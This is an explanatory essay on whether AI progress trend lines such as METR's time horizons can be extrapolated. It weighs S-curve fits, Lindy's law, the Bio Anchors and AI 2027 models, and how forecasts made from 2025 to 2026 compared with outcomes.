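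Company revenue illustrates why people ask for the cause of a trend. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, or nearly sevenfold a year. At that rate it would exceed world output, now about $111 trillion, in a little over four years. World output grows by only 3 to 4 per cent a year, so the two trends cannot both continue for long. Almost everyone expects revenue growth to slow first, because customers have to pay that revenue out of what the world produces. We know this from understanding what revenue is, and could not learn it from the two trends alone.

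### Does a pattern end when its causes do?

Some patterns outlast the causes that first produced them, because people replace a part that fails or work harder to make up for it. Defenders of extrapolation argue that AI progress is such a pattern. A forecaster can name some of its causes, such as more data or a particular training method, but the broader cause behind these is that many people have strong reasons to find another approach when the current one reaches its limit. A forecaster who only asks when each known cause will reach its limit can't account for solutions that nobody has invented yet, and so will tend to predict a slowdown too early.

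Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, gives an example from computing. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, and it is physically impossible to fit a million of them into a square inch. An engineer who used this limit to predict the future of computers would have been wrong, because transistors replaced the tubes.

The objection is good, but it widens the meaning of "generating conditions". If the conditions include people's ability to find replacements, hardly anyone could deny that the pattern lasts only while its conditions do. The argument then needs evidence that these broader conditions are changing. A new training method or a slowdown in chip sales is not enough, because the trend has already continued through earlier replacements and obstacles, and these may be more of the same kind.

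Broad conditions can change too. NASA, the US space agency, received 0.1 per cent of the federal budget when it was founded in 1958. As Carlini recounts, that share grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in another four. Someone who extended the progress of the 1960s would have expected a base on the Moon and people on Mars. Instead, NASA's share of the budget halved within about five years and never recovered. Voters were paying for a programme that earned no money, and its funding fell even though the engineers still had ideas.

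AI companies earn money, so their investors have a reason to continue that taxpayers lacked. But their spending has also grown at a rate that cannot last. By Carlini's figures, the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later. At that rate, it would cost tens of billions by about 2029 and tens of trillions by about 2034, comparable to the annual output of the United States. This part of the trend must slow within about a decade, whatever researchers discover.

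### A line made of many curves

The conditions behind the AI line have been changing for as long as the line has existed, so a defender can say that change is nothing new. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe how a series of temporary improvements can look like one steady trend. They divide a language model's capability into what it can do without step-by-step reasoning, called its base capability, and the boost that reasoning adds:

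horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and base and reasoning each follow an S-curve. On this account, larger models and more data raised base capability until they became too expensive. Training for reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, then kept the total growing.

Ge and colleagues also prove a result for any number of technologies whose effects multiply. In the simplest case, every technology grows at the same exponential rate until it levels off, and they level off one after another. Their combined growth rate is then proportional to the number still growing. With five technologies, it starts at five times the rate of a single one, then falls to four times, then three, and so on until growth stops.

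They conclude that anyone who extends the exponential line is predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, and that "there is no guarantee" of this. That is correct, and it usefully restates what a forecaster has to believe. But the proof starts with a fixed list of technologies, in which case growth should slow each time one levels off. METR's doubling times have become shorter instead, so new sources of growth must have more than made up for any that faded.

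This record is weak evidence that replacements will keep arriving. American economic growth has drawn on many technologies over 150 years, while the AI trend has lasted less than eight years and has included only one or two changes of method as large as the introduction of reasoning.

### Predicting the bend

Knowing the mechanism can let people predict when a line will bend before the data show any sign of it. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others while nobody is immune. Once 1 per cent of the population has had it and become immune, each case infects 2.97 others, a change too small to notice in the number of cases. But someone who knows how the disease spreads can calculate that infections will start to fall when two-thirds of the population is immune. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also uses epidemics as an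 example, and agrees that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand fully what produces it.

His target is people who lack that understanding and predict a bend anyway. Sceptics often point out that every exponential curve eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid. Alexander accepts this but denies that it says anything about when. He gives three examples of forecasters who expected a trend to level off too soon:

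- In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations kept predicting that the fall was about to slow. The rates usually went on falling as before, although South Korea's may recently have levelled off.
- The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly expected yearly additions of solar power to level off, and they kept growing.
- Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading AI models in February 2026, and it put the steepest point of the curve in the past, in June 2025.

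An S-curve of the type in the third example is at half its ceiling when it is steepest. The best models of spring and summer 2025, when the curve was steepest, had horizons of about 1.5 to 2.3 hours, so the ceiling was about 3 to 4.6 hours. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours. The model with separate base and reasoning curves did no better, since it followed METR's line until July 2026 and then levelled off.

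Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The S-curve's much lower average squared error, 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, is therefore weaker evidence of a better fit than it seems. If a curve gives twice the true horizon for two models, it is wrong by 120 minutes for a model with a 2-hour horizon and by 4 minutes for one with a 4-minute horizon. After squaring, the first error counts 900 times as much as the second. A curve fitted to the horizons themselves therefore follows the last few models closely and is barely affected by the early ones, which contain most of the evidence for exponential growth.

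Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast. Alexander overlooks this when he mocks them. Their claim that data alone cannot rule out a plateau was true when they made it, even though the plateau did not come.

The agency's main solar scenarios assumed only policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so they were not simple forecasts. That assumption also makes them a good example of how causal reasoning can go wrong. The analysts knew a great deal about energy, but they held constant a condition that was going to change, and so projected a bend in the trend that did not happen.

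Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong in the same direction. Someone could make an opposite list from NASA's budget, the speed of airliners and the Spanish economy, which stopped growing after 2008 and took most of a decade to recover. Neither list shows how often trends end early, but they do show that the fact that a trend must eventually bend is a poor reason to expect it to bend soon.

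### A rule for ignorance

Alexander also proposes a default for people who know nothing about what produces a trend. It is Lindy's law, by which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted n years, the chance that it will last at least m more is:

n / (n + m)

This is almost the same as Laplace's rule of succession. Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted seven years when Alexander wrote, which gives a 78 per cent chance of at least two more years and an even chance of seven more.

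The answer depends heavily on when one starts counting, and Alexander says that one should count from the last time the trend changed shape. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he places such a change in time horizons at around 2024, when models began to spend more computing power on reasoning before they answered. By 2026 the faster trend was only about two years old, so the same formula gives a 50 per cent chance that it would change within another two years, instead of 22 per cent. The rule also doesn't indicate whether the next change will be a slowdown or an acceleration.

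Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some kinds of thing and not for others. The effect can arise even when a thing's yearly risk of ending is constant, if nobody knows how large that risk is. Suppose half of all trends have a 5 per cent risk of ending each year and the other half have a 50 per cent risk. A new trend has about a 73 per cent chance of surviving its first year. One that has survived seven years is almost certainly of the safer kind, so its chance of surviving another year is about 94 per cent, although its own risk has not changed.

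The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who has only the record. It is weaker where people know of a limit, as they do for spending on training runs. But even a complete outsider can use it to give a rough probability of a bend, which answers the strongest form of the argument, that nobody can say anything about a bend without knowing the mechanism.

### Causal models with weak parts

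If a trend line alone is unreliable, the natural remedy is to model what produces it. Two well-known forecasts of AI progress used such models, but both depended heavily on a number with little evidence behind it.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities across most intellectual work, a level often called artificial general intelligence. Using a method known as Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then how fast the available computation would grow. The growth estimate included progress in algorithms as well as computing power, because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. The central estimate fell in the 2050s, which now looks far too late to most forecasters.

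Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, based mainly on a study of image recognition, and acknowledged that this was the least researched part of the model. Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200 per cent. This underestimate, together with smaller errors, explains why effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

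If the gap between the systems of 2020 and human-level AI were a factor of a trillion, crossing it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would reduce the 22 years to about 13.

Unlike a bare trend line, Bio Anchors also had separate parts, so critics could find the faulty one and replace it. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, that version gave a date of 2030. Haavelmo's forecaster, who knew how a quantity depended on two others, had the same advantage when one of them changed.

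The other example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its forecasters wanted to know when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One version of their model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave about 40 per cent of its weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then:

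45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 45, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. One of the forecasters thought that a horizon of about six weeks of work, or roughly 250 hours, would be enough. Getting there from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, or 29 months. If the AI of 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 billionths of a second, the starting point would be 60 billion times lower. By the same formula, the horizon would still reach 250 hours in just under 45 months, less than 16 months longer than from 15 minutes.

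The forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today, but it does depend on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The ten doublings would take 45 months if they did not get faster, 36 months if each were 5 per cent shorter than the last, and 20 months if each were 20 per cent shorter. The forecasters gave only brief reasons for the 10 per cent figure, such as that a year-long task may need few skills beyond those for a week-long one. At first they also treated the figure as exactly known. The full model then added a further speed-up from AI systems helping with research.

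The forecasters later corrected several mistakes and gave the figure a range. They also replied that making a best guess about each factor is better than leaving it out. This is a fair defence of including acceleration, since leaving it out amounts to guessing that it is zero. But putting a guess into a formula does not make it evidence, and a model with nine adjustable numbers can match a dozen data points in very many ways. Meeting the critics' demand therefore requires measuring how strong the causes are, as well as naming them.

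### Which height brings which ability

Another criticism would apply even if the line were perfectly reliable. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* is an article on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. It accepts, without asking for a mechanism, that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But it argues that people usually want to know what AI will be able to do, and they cannot read that from the line's height on a graph. For example, they cannot work out how well a language model will play chess from its perplexity, a measure calculated from the model's loss.

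Fithian reports that Steinhardt has compared METR's graph to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that alerted people to climate change. The comparison suits the graph's role as a warning, but climate scientists can also estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Nobody has a similar formula for estimating how a given time horizon will affect the world.

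Measures that are closer to real work reduce this problem. A 40-hour horizon is much better evidence of whether a model can write a program than its perplexity is. Mathematics shows how much uncertainty remains. By September 2026, AI systems were solving most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to having expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, by the end of 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054.

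The error can also go the other way. METR found that models that could complete days-long programming tasks failed to design useful tests of AI. Knowing what drives the trend line would not in itself prevent either error, because both come from not knowing what a given score means.

### How the forecasts turned out

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. The table gives some of the results. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems, and the time horizon in the table is METR's stricter one, which requires success 80 per cent of the time.

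| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
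| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

These results count against predictions of an early slowdown. They are weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because all the rows depend on the same companies and methods, and one unexpectedly fast period could have made every forecast too low at once. Eighteen months is also too short to test predictions about 2030.

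The results do not show that the trend line was reliable either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older, slower trend, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the two. A forecaster who had extended the longer record would also have predicted too little progress. The table below starts from GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours in August 2025 and compares several forecasts for November 2026 with the 40 hours that AI had reached by then. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the ratios are approximate.

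| Forecast | Horizon in November 2026 (hours) | Actual horizon ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 2.3 | 17 |
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues | 3 to 4.6 | 9 to 13 |
| Doubling every 7 months (record since 2019) | 10 | 4 |
| Doubling every 165 days (METR's earlier estimate for models from 2023 on) | 16 | 2.6 |

The line did better than the plateau, but it was still off by a factor of between 2.6 and 4 after only 15 months. Faster progress is as much a failure of the line as a slowdown would be, though many critics wrongly assumed that the line could fail only through a slowdown. If METR is right that AI systems have begun to speed up the research, then one of the conditions that produced the trend changed and the old slope stopped holding, as one would expect from the first three steps of the critics' argument.

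People who refuse to rely on a trend still have to plan for something, and they often plan for AI to stay as it is now. That forecast, shown in the first row, was the worst in the table.

### Two ways to trust a line

Trusting a trend line can mean using it as the default forecast, the middle of the range of outcomes one considers possible, or it can mean expecting the outcome to be close to the line. The four-step argument is much stronger against the second kind of trust than against the first.

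Suppose a forecaster gives progress a 40 per cent chance of ending up above the line, a 40 per cent chance of ending up below it, and a 20 per cent chance of staying on it. The line is probably wrong, but it is still the median, and moving the forecast up or down would make it worse. A critic who says that nobody can tell which way the line will bend has therefore given no reason to forecast less progress, because that would require evidence that progress is more likely to end up below the line than above it.

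AI's growing help with research is a reason to expect progress over the next year or so to be at least as fast as the recent trend. Limits on spending and computing power are a reason to expect those inputs to grow more slowly by the early 2030s, though better algorithms could make up for some of the slowdown. Both reasons come from partial knowledge of the mechanism, which a forecaster can use to adjust the trend line without a complete theory of AI progress.

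Expecting the outcome to be close to the line is much harder to justify, because a small error in the slope makes the forecast less accurate the further ahead it goes. Suppose the horizon is now one working week and the fitted trend is 2.8 doublings a year, the rate METR found for models from 2023 on. The table shows the horizon in working weeks if the true rate is 1.8, 2.8 or 3.8 doublings a year.

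| Years ahead | 1.8 doublings a year | 2.8 doublings a year | 3.8 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 49 | 194 |
| 5 | 512 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

METR's own estimates of the rate run from 1.9 to 3.3, depending on the period, so this range is not unreasonably wide. The highest forecast is four times the lowest after one year and about a thousand times the lowest after five. At five years, the trend line itself gives a figure of more than 300 years of work, which is too long to test on any person or machine. Only the one-year forecast is an adjacent case in Mill's sense.

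Carlini recommended error bars of about this width in March 2025. Carlini would not have been surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most or all economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. Carlini also suspected that some fundamental obstacle would eventually stop exponential progress, but admitted having no idea what it would be. Carlini suggested that anyone who feels sure of such an obstacle name something language models will never do, and agree to change their mind if the models do it.

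The trend line is still useful with wide error bars, but they change what people can do with it. A company deciding how many programmers to hire next year can plan around the middle figure and correct the plan if that figure turns out to be wrong. A government writing rules that will still be in force in five years needs them to work whether AI can by then do ten years of a person's work on its own or has barely improved.
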